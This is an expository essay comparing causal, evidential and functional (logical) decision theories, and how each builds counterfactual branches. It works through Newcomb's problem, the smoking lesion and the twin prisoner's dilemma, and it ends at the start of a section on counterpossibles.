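# Counterfactuals in Logical and Causal Decision Theory: Newcomb's Problem and Other Dilemmas with a Predictor

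## What a decision theory has to imagine

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Most of its rules have the agent imagine choosing each option, judge how things would go, and compare the results. Because the agent will take only one option, these judgments are counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be the case if something were different from how it is. Nobody needs a theory of counterfactuals in ordinary life, but philosophers came to need one because of a family of puzzles about a predictor, someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and sets up the situation according to the forecast. When the agent imagines choosing differently, followers of causal decision theory (CDT) hold the forecast fixed, while followers of logical decision theory (LDT) let it change along with the choice. As a result, they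 recommend different acts, including in some cases where one of the options is fatal.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents the difficulty in its simplest form, with a deterministic program running in a deterministic environment. The program will select exactly one action. To evaluate the other actions, someone has to construct a world in which the program does something it does not do, and there is more than one way to construct it. A hypothetical situation built to evaluate one option is called a branch.

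### Expected utility

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Her utilities, numbers for how much she wants each outcome, are these:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Studying makes the student more likely to pass, so she should weight each utility by its probability given her choice. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Then the expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study. The argument for staying in bed is that not studying "dominates", because it is better both if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). This argument wrongly treats the result as settled before she chooses.

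Those weighted averages are expected utilities. For any act *a*, the general form is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o*, supposing *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and P(*o*, supposing *a*) is its probability in the branch where the agent does *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from a formula of this shape and treat the rival theories as rival readings of the words "supposing *a*". They lean on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, who showed in 1999 that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms will maximise expected utility on either the causal or the evidential reading. The axioms leave the reading open. So the quarrel is not about what outcomes are worth, or about whether to average over them. It is about what goes into the branch.

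### Learning that one has acted, and supposing that one acts

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act *a* using the conditional probability of each outcome *o* given *a*, written P(*o* | *a*). This is the probability of both together divided by the probability of *a*. It measures how confident the agent would be in *o* after learning that she had done *a*.

Learning that something happened can lead to a different conclusion than supposing that it had. Schwarz's example is Nazi Germany's attempt to build nuclear weapons. If we learned that the attempt had in fact succeeded in 1944, we would keep everything else we know about the war as evidence, including that Hitler never used such a weapon, and infer that something had stopped him, perhaps sabotage. But when we ask what would have happened if the attempt had succeeded, we let the later history change, and conclude that Hitler would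 probably have used the bomb and might have won the war.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday example. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she learned that she had picked up the $1, she would conclude that she must have had a good reason, such as, maybe, a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer.

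Suppose that before she approaches the money, she thinks there is a 2% chance that there is such a buyer, and knows that she will take the $1 if there is and the $100 if there isn't. Conditioning on "I take the $1" discards every possibility in which she takes the $100 and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Those all include a buyer, so the $1 bill appears to be worth $1,000. This correctly predicts how much she will have if she turns out to take the $1, but it is a poor guide to what she would get by taking it.

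A defender of EDT can answer that the agent will look around before choosing. Once she has seen that there is no buyer, her own act gives her no further evidence about him. This answer handles many cases, but Soares and Fallenstein describe one where it does not obviously apply. An agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it is probably damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the best action can look worse than the poor one. And if the agent is completely certain that it will not do *a*, the probability conditional on *a* is undefined, because its definition divides by zero.

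### Nearest worlds, imaging, intervention

In 1968 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed another way to suppose things, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains it, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the nearest world where A holds, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. If A holds in no world, the conditional counts as true by default, which is awkward for reasoning about impossible suppositions. For choices, the nearest world is usually understood as one that matches ours up to about the moment of the act, departs from it just enough to let the act happen, and then follows the ordinary laws.

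David Lewis, who developed a similar account, doubted that there is always a single nearest world. There may be no fact, for example, about whether a coin I didn't toss would have landed heads. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows how this can distort an expected utility calculation. Suppose a bet that pays $1 on heads is offered at a price of $100, so that taking it means losing either $99 or $100. If neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true in any world, both get probability zero. The bet's expected utility is then zero, and taking it looks no worse than declining. Lewis's remedy was to let the counterfactuals fix chances instead of outcomes, so that if I took the bet, there would be an even chance of each loss.

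Imaging turns the same idea into an operation on probabilities. It moves each world's probability to the nearest world in which the agent does *a*, or divides it among several such worlds, whereas conditioning discards the worlds in which she does not do *a*. The probability of C imaged on *a* is the sum, over all worlds W, of P(W) times the share of W's probability that ends up in worlds where C holds.

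In the two-bill example, the 98% probability on worlds without a buyer moves to worlds that still have no buyer but in which she takes the $1. The 2% on worlds with a buyer stays where it was. Taking the $1 is then worth 0.98 × $1 + 0.02 × $1,000, or $20.98, and taking the $100 is worth $100.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a similar account using diagrams. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here one arrow runs from the buyer's presence to the agent's choice of bill, and arrows run from both of those to the money she ends up with. An intervention, written do(X = x), cuts every arrow leading into X, sets X to x, and recomputes only the variables downstream of X. So do(bill = $1) cuts the arrow from buyer to bill. The probability that the buyer is present stays at 2%, and the expected amount of money is again $20.98.

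The procedure is mechanical once someone has drawn the graph, but drawing it requires deciding what counts as a node. Soares and Fallenstein object that a faithful description of a real agent would contain many transistors or neurons and no single node for "the action". Treating the choice as one node discards detail that might matter, for instance if some choices take so much computation that the machine overheats.

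### The theories and their names

EDT recommends the act that would be the best news about how things are. CDT recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. LDT recommends choosing as though you were settling the output of your decision function, and taking into account everything that depends on that output. Your decision function is the mathematical function that maps your beliefs, goals and observations to a choice.

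The debate developed around a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick presented it as a conflict between maximising expected utility (with conditional probabilities) and choosing the dominant option, two principles that had both seemed safe. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Stalnaker suggested resolving the conflict by replacing the conditional probability in the expected utility calculation with the probability of the counterfactual "if I did *a*, *o* would result". Gibbard and Harper developed this suggestion into a theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) and distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in getting what the agent wants. Lewis published his own version in *Causal decision theory* (1981), where he remarked that the existing versions were more alike than they appeared.

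Gallow's later comparison supports him. Given some assumptions about how much the counterfactuals settle, the formulas of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Brian Skyrms, Howard Sobel and Joyce all give the same values. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that "counterfactual decision theory" is different from CDT and better. Gallow replies that the founders of CDT were using counterfactuals all along, and the textual evidence seems to support Gallow.

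Logical decision theory came later, and much of it came from outside philosophy departments. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, its forerunners include a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, Wei Dai's 2009 work on what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), and Yudkowsky's 2010 work on timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper uses the name "functional decision theory" (FDT), and Levinstein and Soares defend the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

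The labels overlap, and writers use them inconsistently. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories. In his draft *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky, a committed proponent, treats timeless decision theory as the special case that adds nodes for logical facts to an ordinary causal graph and then intervenes on them. Another theory in the family takes "my algorithm outputs *a*" as a premise and proves what follows.

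In UDT, by contrast, an updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule assigning a choice to every observation it might make, and rates policies by its prior, the probabilities it had before making any of the observations in the problem. Yudkowsky's draft presents FDT as a choice among policies and calls it updateless. The 2017 paper presents it as a choice among acts, though a footnote states a preference for policies and says the difference does not matter for the cases treated there.

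### Why a predictor makes trouble

In most decisions, the readings of "supposing *a*" agree. If everything correlated with the agent's act is correlated with it because the act causes it, then learning that she did *a*, intervening on *a*, and supposing that her decision function returned *a* all yield the same probabilities. The student can use any of the three readings when deciding whether to study for her exam.

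A predictor breaks this condition. The forecast matches the choice, often very reliably, but the choice cannot have caused it because the forecast came first. Both depend on how the agent reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If 6288 + 1048 is entered into each, both will show 7336, though no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two things are subjunctively dependent when both would differ if the same function had a different output.

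In evidential decision theory, the agent conditions on the act, treating it as evidence about the forecast. In causal decision theory, the agent intervenes on the act, which disconnects it from the reasoning behind it and leaves the probability of the forecast unchanged. In logical decision theory (LDT), the agent intervenes on the output of the decision function, so both the act and the forecast change. The drawback of LDT is that a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to suppose something impossible when considering any output except the actual one.

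The theories can recommend different actions even when the predictor is imperfect, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of an artificial agent whose own programmers can predict its choices with 90% accuracy.

It is not clear that looking to the nearest world gives the causal answer here. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that a very reliable predictor is presumably right in nearby worlds too. If so, the forecast is also different in the nearest world where the agent chooses differently, so Gibbard and Harper's formula lets the forecast vary with the act. Dorst also gives an example without a predictor. If I go to the zoo today, then a year ago I was one year away from going to the zoo; if I stay home, I wasn't. That fact about last year depends on my choice, but I don't cause it.

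The argument depends on what counts as near. If worlds are ranked by how well their past matches ours, the nearest world is one where the forecast stays the same and the predictor is wrong. That ranking is reasonable, but the word "similar" does not require it. Skyrms distrusted ordinary subjunctive sentences as ambiguous, so he explicitly held fixed whatever lies outside the agent's causal influence. Pearl-style interventions do the same through the causal graph. In both approaches, the causal theorist stipulates that the forecast stays fixed in the imagined branch.

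Yudkowsky argues that nobody can refute a rule for building branches by inspecting one, because there are no alternative Earths to look at. Only the branch for the act the agent actually takes can be checked, and he argues that CDT can get that branch wrong by giving the predictor's forecast a probability that the agent would abandon on learning what she had done. A causal theorist can answer that the branch was meant to compare acts while holding equal everything beyond the agent's influence, not to predict what would happen.

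## Newcomb's problem: changing the act or changing the decision function

William Newcomb's puzzle has two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right about 99% of such choices has already forecast hers. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast that she would one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. Nothing will change the contents now.

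| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which choice it is. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured two-boxing and 31% favoured one-boxing.

### The three calculations

Yudkowsky and Soares write out each theory as a procedure that an agent could follow to the letter. Let V be the value of the outcome, here simply in dollars, and let E stand for expectation. A CDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest

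E(V | do(ACT = *a*)).

Her causal graph has a node for her predisposition, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. A further arrow runs from the prediction to box B, and arrows run from box B and from the act to V. She sets the node for her act, which cuts the arrow coming into it from her predisposition. Only V lies downstream of the act, so the probability *p* that box B is full is the same in both branches:

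- one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. If she can follow this reasoning, she knows that she will two-box and that the predictor probably foresaw it. Her *p* is then about 0.01, and she expects about $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one.

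An FDT agent picks the output *a* with the highest

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)).

Here P stands for her probabilities, G for her graph and x for her observations, so FDT(P, G, x) names the output of her decision function on exactly the inputs she has. In her graph, a node for this output replaces the node for her predisposition. It has an arrow to her act and an arrow to the prediction, and it is the node she sets. Both the act and the prediction are downstream, so the probability of a full box is 0.99 in one branch and 0.01 in the other:

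- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes only box B.

The graph is somewhat circular, because one of its nodes stands for the output of the calculation that uses the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent needs only a name for that output, not its value, and that a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. They worry more about where the graph comes from. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, so the theory has to take the graph as given.

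By conditioning on her act, an EDT agent gets the same two figures as the FDT agent. The box is full with probability 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print her one-boxing figure as $999,000, but 0.99 × $1,000,000 is $990,000. Conditioning on one-boxing works only if she is not already certain that she will two-box.

An EDT agent would take one box even if the predictor were much less accurate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replaces the 99% with an accuracy R. One-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 to the agent and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so she one-boxes whenever R is above 0.5005. Nozick guessed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

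People often object that FDT undermines itself. Once the FDT agent has finished her calculation, she expects to one-box and is 99% sure that box B is full, so it seems she should take the other $1,000 as well. But to evaluate taking both boxes, she has to set the node for her decision function to two-boxing, and in that branch box B is probably empty. She was confident that the box was full only because she expected her function to output one-boxing.

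### Dominance

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whether box B is full or empty, so it dominates. Neal recounts Nozick's illustration of this point, in which a friend sits on the far side of the boxes and can see into the open back of box B. The friend is not allowed to speak, but the agent knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes in either case.

The argument from dominance, like the student's argument for staying in bed, works only if the choice makes no difference to which column of the table the agent is in. The two sides disagree about whether it makes a difference.

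Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every way of constructing counterfactual branches has its own dominance principle. Two-boxing dominates if we hold fixed everything that the act doesn't cause, but switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off if we hold fixed the link between forecast and choice. If we defined dominance by conditional expectations, EDT's recommendations would always dominate. They compare the causal version to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

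I take this to remove dominance as an independent argument for two-boxing, but it doesn't show that the causal branch is the wrong one.

A causal theorist can answer that the imagined calculator fairly represents what she wants, because she is asking what this act would cause given how things already stand, and the money is either in the box or it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge the theories by how much money each theory's followers earn. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality.

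### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem, which Skyrms published in 1980, is a serious difficulty for the view that one-boxing is right only because it is good news. In this problem, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Smoking itself does not cause the cancer, and 1% of people without the lesion also get it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

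Most people think she should smoke. Yet Gibbard and Harper noticed that the case has the same probabilities and payoffs as Newcomb's problem. The lesion corresponds to a predisposition to two-box, cancer to an empty box, and smoking to taking the extra $1,000. An EDT agent therefore refrains from smoking for the same reason she one-boxes, and a CDT agent smokes for the same reason she two-boxes. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent could not consistently one-box and smoke.

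An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The predictor has a model of her decision function, but whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on what that function would output. In her graph for the smoking case, the node for her decision function has an arrow to her act but none to the lesion or the cancer.

Yudkowsky argued earlier that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking case. A CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to one-box if it is offered before the predictor makes the forecast, because it raises her chance of getting $1,000,000. She will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, offered before the cancer spreads, because it does not improve her chance of survival. A causal theorist can agree with all of this, since the early commitment to one-box would cause a favourable forecast, while a choice made in front of the boxes comes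 too late to do so.

To calculate what an FDT agent would do, Yudkowsky and Soares have to say how the lesion leads people to smoke. They suppose that people with it value smoking at $1,000 and people without it value smoking at −$1. These are different utility functions, so they belong to different decision functions, and the agent cannot tell which of the two she is running. Let *p* now be her probability of having the lesion, and *q* the probability that the decision function of people without it outputs smoking. For the function that likes smoking, the two branches are worth:

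- smoking: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- refraining: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of avoiding a $1,000,000 loss, and the $990,000 is the expected value of a 99% chance. Setting the function's output does not change *p*, the probability that this function controls her act. Since smoking is worth $1,000, the expected value of smoking is higher by *p* × $1,000.

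The calculation is odd because the agent has to choose without knowing what she likes. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this oddity to defend EDT. In his "tickle defence", the agent notices her craving for a cigarette and infers from it that she probably has the lesion. Whether she then smokes is no further evidence, so EDT lets her smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and add that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. An EDT agent can believe in the correlation only if she wrongly takes herself to be like people who decide differently. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

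Neal tries to repair it instead. Suppose everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking and cancer are correlated but that neither causes the other. The lesion can then produce the correlation only by affecting which decision rule people use. There is no craving to notice, so the tickle defence does not apply, and EDT seems to recommend not smoking. It also seems to recommend paying a small sum to find out whether one has the lesion, then smoking whatever the answer is. Neal finds that clearly irrational. By the reasoning Yudkowsky and Soares use, an FDT agent should smoke in this version too, because the output of her decision function has no effect on the lesion, even though the lesion affects which function she has.

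### Predictors who do not model the agent

FDT's different treatment of the two cases depends on the predictor having something like a model of the agent. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most predictors would not need one. The predictor might check only the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It might know how she has behaved in the past, or have painted box A in her favourite colour, knowing that she will find it hard to leave behind. None of these methods involves running her decision function. On the most natural reading, FDT treats such forecasts as mere correlations and recommends two-boxing, so it gives up one-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate the theory.

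Neal shows that a predictor of this kind could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor who forecasts that each person will do what most of their group does will be right about 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. By randomising some of the forecasts, the predictor can be right about 77% of both, far above the 50.05% at which EDT switches to one-boxing. But if the agent knows her group and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT also recommends taking both.

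Abram Demski, who works on logical decision theory, suggested to MacAskill that a defender of FDT could accept two-boxing in these cases. In some problems, the act is evidence about what is in the box even though the contents don't depend on the decision function, and it isn't obvious that anyone should one-box in those. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation or some other method. This fairly describes how many people react to the puzzle, but it is a weaker objection to someone who wants to one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because they already need a reason to ignore some correlations.

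Demski also replies that nationality may not merely correlate with the choice. For example, 10% of Scots might have read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale might have influenced a particular Scot's decision to two-box. If her reasoning had come out differently, the reasoning of the others who read it might have too. The forecast would then depend on her decision function, though much more weakly than if the predictor had simulated her.

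Even a weak dependence of box B's contents on the output of her function can make one-boxing better. Suppose box B is full with probability *p*₁ in the branch where her function outputs one-boxing and *p*₂ in the branch where it outputs two-boxing. One-boxing is better if *p*₁ × $1,000,000 is more than *p*₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so *p*₁ has to exceed *p*₂ by more than 0.001. If the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, a difference of ten percentage points in that share between the branches is a hundred times this threshold. But if the predictor goes by what most Scots do, the same difference has no effect unless it changes the majority, as Demski acknowledges. FDT's recommendation can therefore change with details of the dependence that nobody yet knows how to measure.

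Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, derives the same threshold differently, by asking which decision theory would leave people best off on average if a policy-maker could choose one for a whole population to follow. The model has an arrow from a person's decision theory to the prediction. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if people follow CDT than if they follow EDT. Assuming people have accurate beliefs and EDT leads them to one-box, CDT does better when Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which here is 0.001.

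A predictor's track record does not reveal Δ. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, teaching everyone a new decision theory does not change its forecasts, so Δ is zero however accurate they were before. If the predictor reads eye movements or brain activity, teaching the theory may change the forecasts. However, Sjölander's comparison is about which theory to promote, so a CDT agent already standing in front of the boxes can accept it and still take both boxes.

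Neal argues that two-boxing is correct when the predictor relies on groups, and illustrates this with a simpler, "impersonal" case. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people in the population would do. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is, say, either 80% or 20%. A participant who thinks she is typical will treat her own choice as evidence about the majority, so under EDT she should one-box. But box B is full for everyone or for no one, and either way two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

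Neal thinks that the ordinary problem with a group-based predictor differs mainly in having messier causal links. In a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, the predictor might reach 80% accuracy using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. Neal argues that if the agent knew exactly how these things were linked to her choice, she would clearly do best to take both boxes, whatever the links were, so she should also take both without knowing. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, rejects this kind of argument. The agent's act is evidence about the box only until she learns about the links, so Ahmed sees no inconsistency in choosing differently before and after.

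### Small changes that reverse the recommendation

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes too much of small physical differences. Suppose a physical condition, S, inclines people to one-box and also, through some mechanism, causes money to be in box B. This resembles the lesion, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the mechanism includes a person who checks for S and fills the box if it is present. A defender of FDT would presumably call this person a predictor and recommend one-boxing. Why should it matter that the causal path runs through a person? We could also make S gradually more complicated and more like an agent, and at some point a tiny change would have to reverse the recommendation.

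Demski answers that every theory of this kind has sudden reversals. Expected utility theory recommends an act with an expected utility of 1 over one with 0.999, and a slight change in the numbers can reverse that. CDT can also switch when a small physical change alters the causal structure. This seems right about the jump itself. The complaint that the dividing line is arbitrary needs a different answer, and FDT has one in the case of the go-between. If the person looks only at S, and S is not a model of the agent's decision function, then setting the function's output changes neither S nor the contents of the box, so FDT recommends two-boxing with or without the go-between.

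That answer depends heavily on what counts as a model of the decision function, and MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about this. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite abroad. Nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct, and the same is true of a predictor's simulation and the agent it is meant to simulate. Demski agrees that this is a big challenge, but thinks that we need facts about which computation a physical system is performing anyway, for instance to say which systems are suffering. That is a reason to look for an account of such facts, and FDT will remain unclear in borderline cases until someone finds one.

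### One-boxing without leaving CDT's formula

Two proposals lead to one-boxing while keeping the causal theorist's way of calculating expected utility. Neal's applies when the predictor is almost perfect. Neal argues that a predictor could be this accurate about human participants only by simulating their thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. On a functionalist view of the mind, anything that does the right processing is conscious, so the simulated participant would have the same experiences as the real one. Someone deciding in front of the boxes therefore could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one.

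If she is the simulation, her choice causes the forecast. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and cares about how much the real participant receives. One-boxing costs $1,000 if she is real and puts $1,000,000 in the box if she is the simulation. On average it gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it. Neal adds that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, the best plan may be to choose at random.

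Demski's version of FDT and Neal's version of CDT thus largely agree about what to do: take both boxes if the predictor only sorts people into groups, and one box if the predictor simulates them. They disagree if the agent somehow knows that she is the real participant, or if the predictor works out her choice by studying her decision function without creating anyone who could mistake themselves for her. In both cases, CDT recommends two-boxing, while FDT still recommends one-boxing.

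*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) changes what the counterfactuals are about instead of who the agent might be. Under the counterfactual formula that Stalnaker suggested, the value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 times the probability of "if I took one box, box B would be full". To derive two-boxing from this formula, a causal theorist must also assume that the forecast stays fixed. The probability of the counterfactual then equals the probability that box B is full.

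Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued in 1992 that this assumption treats causal independence and counterfactual independence as the same thing. Fourny illustrates the difference with entangled particles. Measurements on two such particles can be related so that if one result had been different, the other would have been too, although neither causes the other. Fourny therefore drops the assumption and supposes that the predictor would have been right whichever option the agent took. "If I took one box, box B would be full" and "if I took both, box B would be empty" then both have probability 1, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

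Fourny calls the result non-Nashian decision theory. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium in game theory, in which each player's strategy is best assuming the other players would keep theirs if she changed hers. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) explains that the one-boxer means that in the closest world where she takes both boxes, the predictor foresaw it and left box B empty. This claim does not involve backward causation. Fourny concludes that Newcomb's problem is underspecified, because its description does not determine which world is closest.

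That diagnosis fits with Dorst's point that a reliable predictor is presumably right in nearby worlds too. But it leaves open when a prediction, or anything else in the past, should vary with the choice. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) describes counterfactual dependence as statistical dependence that ignores the direction of time. If statistical dependence were enough, the agent with the possible lesion would have to suppose that she would be healthier if she refrained from smoking, which is the mistake critics find in EDT. Fourny insists that the new theory is not EDT, since its counterfactuals are not conditional probabilities. But to differ from EDT in the smoking case, the theory needs a reason why the forecast would have been different and the lesion would not. In FDT, the reason is that the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision function and the lesion does not.

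## The prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy: supposing a mathematical falsehood

In Newcomb's problem, people can argue about whether the forecast really depends on the agent's reasoning. This is harder to dispute when the other party is a copy of her. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. They reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know it. Each cares only about her own winnings. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent's payoffs are:

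| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is Newcomb's problem under another description. The twin's cooperation corresponds to box B being full, and the player's defection corresponds to taking the extra $1,000.

A CDT agent holds her twin's act fixed when she compares her own options. If *p* is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she defects. Her twin defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000.

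An FDT agent varies the output of the function that both prisoners compute. Her graph has one node for this output, with an arrow to each prisoner's act. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which is worth $1,000. She therefore cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her own cooperation would be excellent evidence of her twin's.

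If the copies are exact and nothing random interferes, the prisoners can only end up in the top left or bottom right cell of the table. But the argument for defecting compares the two cells in each column, one of which is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, object that CDT holds one prisoner's act constant while varying the other's, although logic rules out any difference between them. A causal theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the comparison was meant to isolate what her own act would cause.

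Causal theorists can also explain the appeal of cooperating in other ways. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's advice to selfish twins insane, but points out that a CDT agent will cooperate if she cares enough about the other prisoner. If she values her twin's dollars as much as her own, cooperating is the dominant act. When the twin cooperates, the two of them get $2,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects. When the twin defects, they get $1,001,000 if she cooperates and $2,000 if she defects.

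MacAskill suggests in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that CDT can judge characters as well as acts. Defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance if other people can tell what sort of person you are. These suggestions help explain why cooperative people might do well, but they don't give a selfish agent who meets her copy only once a reason to cooperate, so the disagreement about that case remains.

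### A branch that contradicts mathematics

Suppose an FDT agent's decision function in fact returns "defect". To evaluate cooperating, the agent has to suppose that the same function returns "cooperate" on the same input, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. A counterfactual with an impossible supposition is called a counterpossible.

While deliberating, the agent doesn't know which of her two branches is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares find this somewhat reassuring, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The agent also needs to evaluate only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as those about how a forecast of her choice would change if her function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore regard the difficulty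 as technical rather than philosophical, though they concede that it is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

Ignorance can't be the whole answer, because the agent may know the output. An FDT agent who has just cooperated will still say that if her function had returned "defect", she would have received $1,000. People make similar claims about mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of P = NP, which says that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If P were equal to NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That conditional would not seem false even if someone proved that P and NP are different.

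### Why the standard semantics gives no ranking

The standard account of Stalnaker and Lewis evaluates a counterfactual at the nearest possible worlds where its supposition holds. If the supposition holds in no possible world, the counterfactual is called a counterpossible and is trivially true, just as it is trivially true that every unicorn in an empty field is white.

This would ruin FDT's calculation. Suppose again that the function in fact returns "defect". "If it returned 'cooperate', I would get $1,000,000" is then true, but so is "if it returned 'cooperate', I would get nothing". All four payoffs in the table have probability 1 in the branch for cooperating. These probabilities add up to 4, so they can't be the weights of an average. If the agent multiplied them by the payoffs anyway, cooperating would come to $2,002,000, which is more than she can get in any outcome. The calculation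 would therefore always give the higher value to whichever option her function doesn't return.

Working out the consequences by proof leads to the same problem. Schwarz compares FDT's suppositions to proofs by contradiction, as when a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime and accepts everything that follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, we can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 is not 6288, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence. So if FDT recommended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz writes that if the supposition works this way, "FDT is doomed". A program that compares its options by searching for proofs of their consequences has to guard against the same problem.

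MacAskill doubts that looking for the closest impossible world would help. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might have no atoms or electrons. The agent would then find that every output except the actual one leads to a world with nothing of value.

### Counterpossibles that seem false

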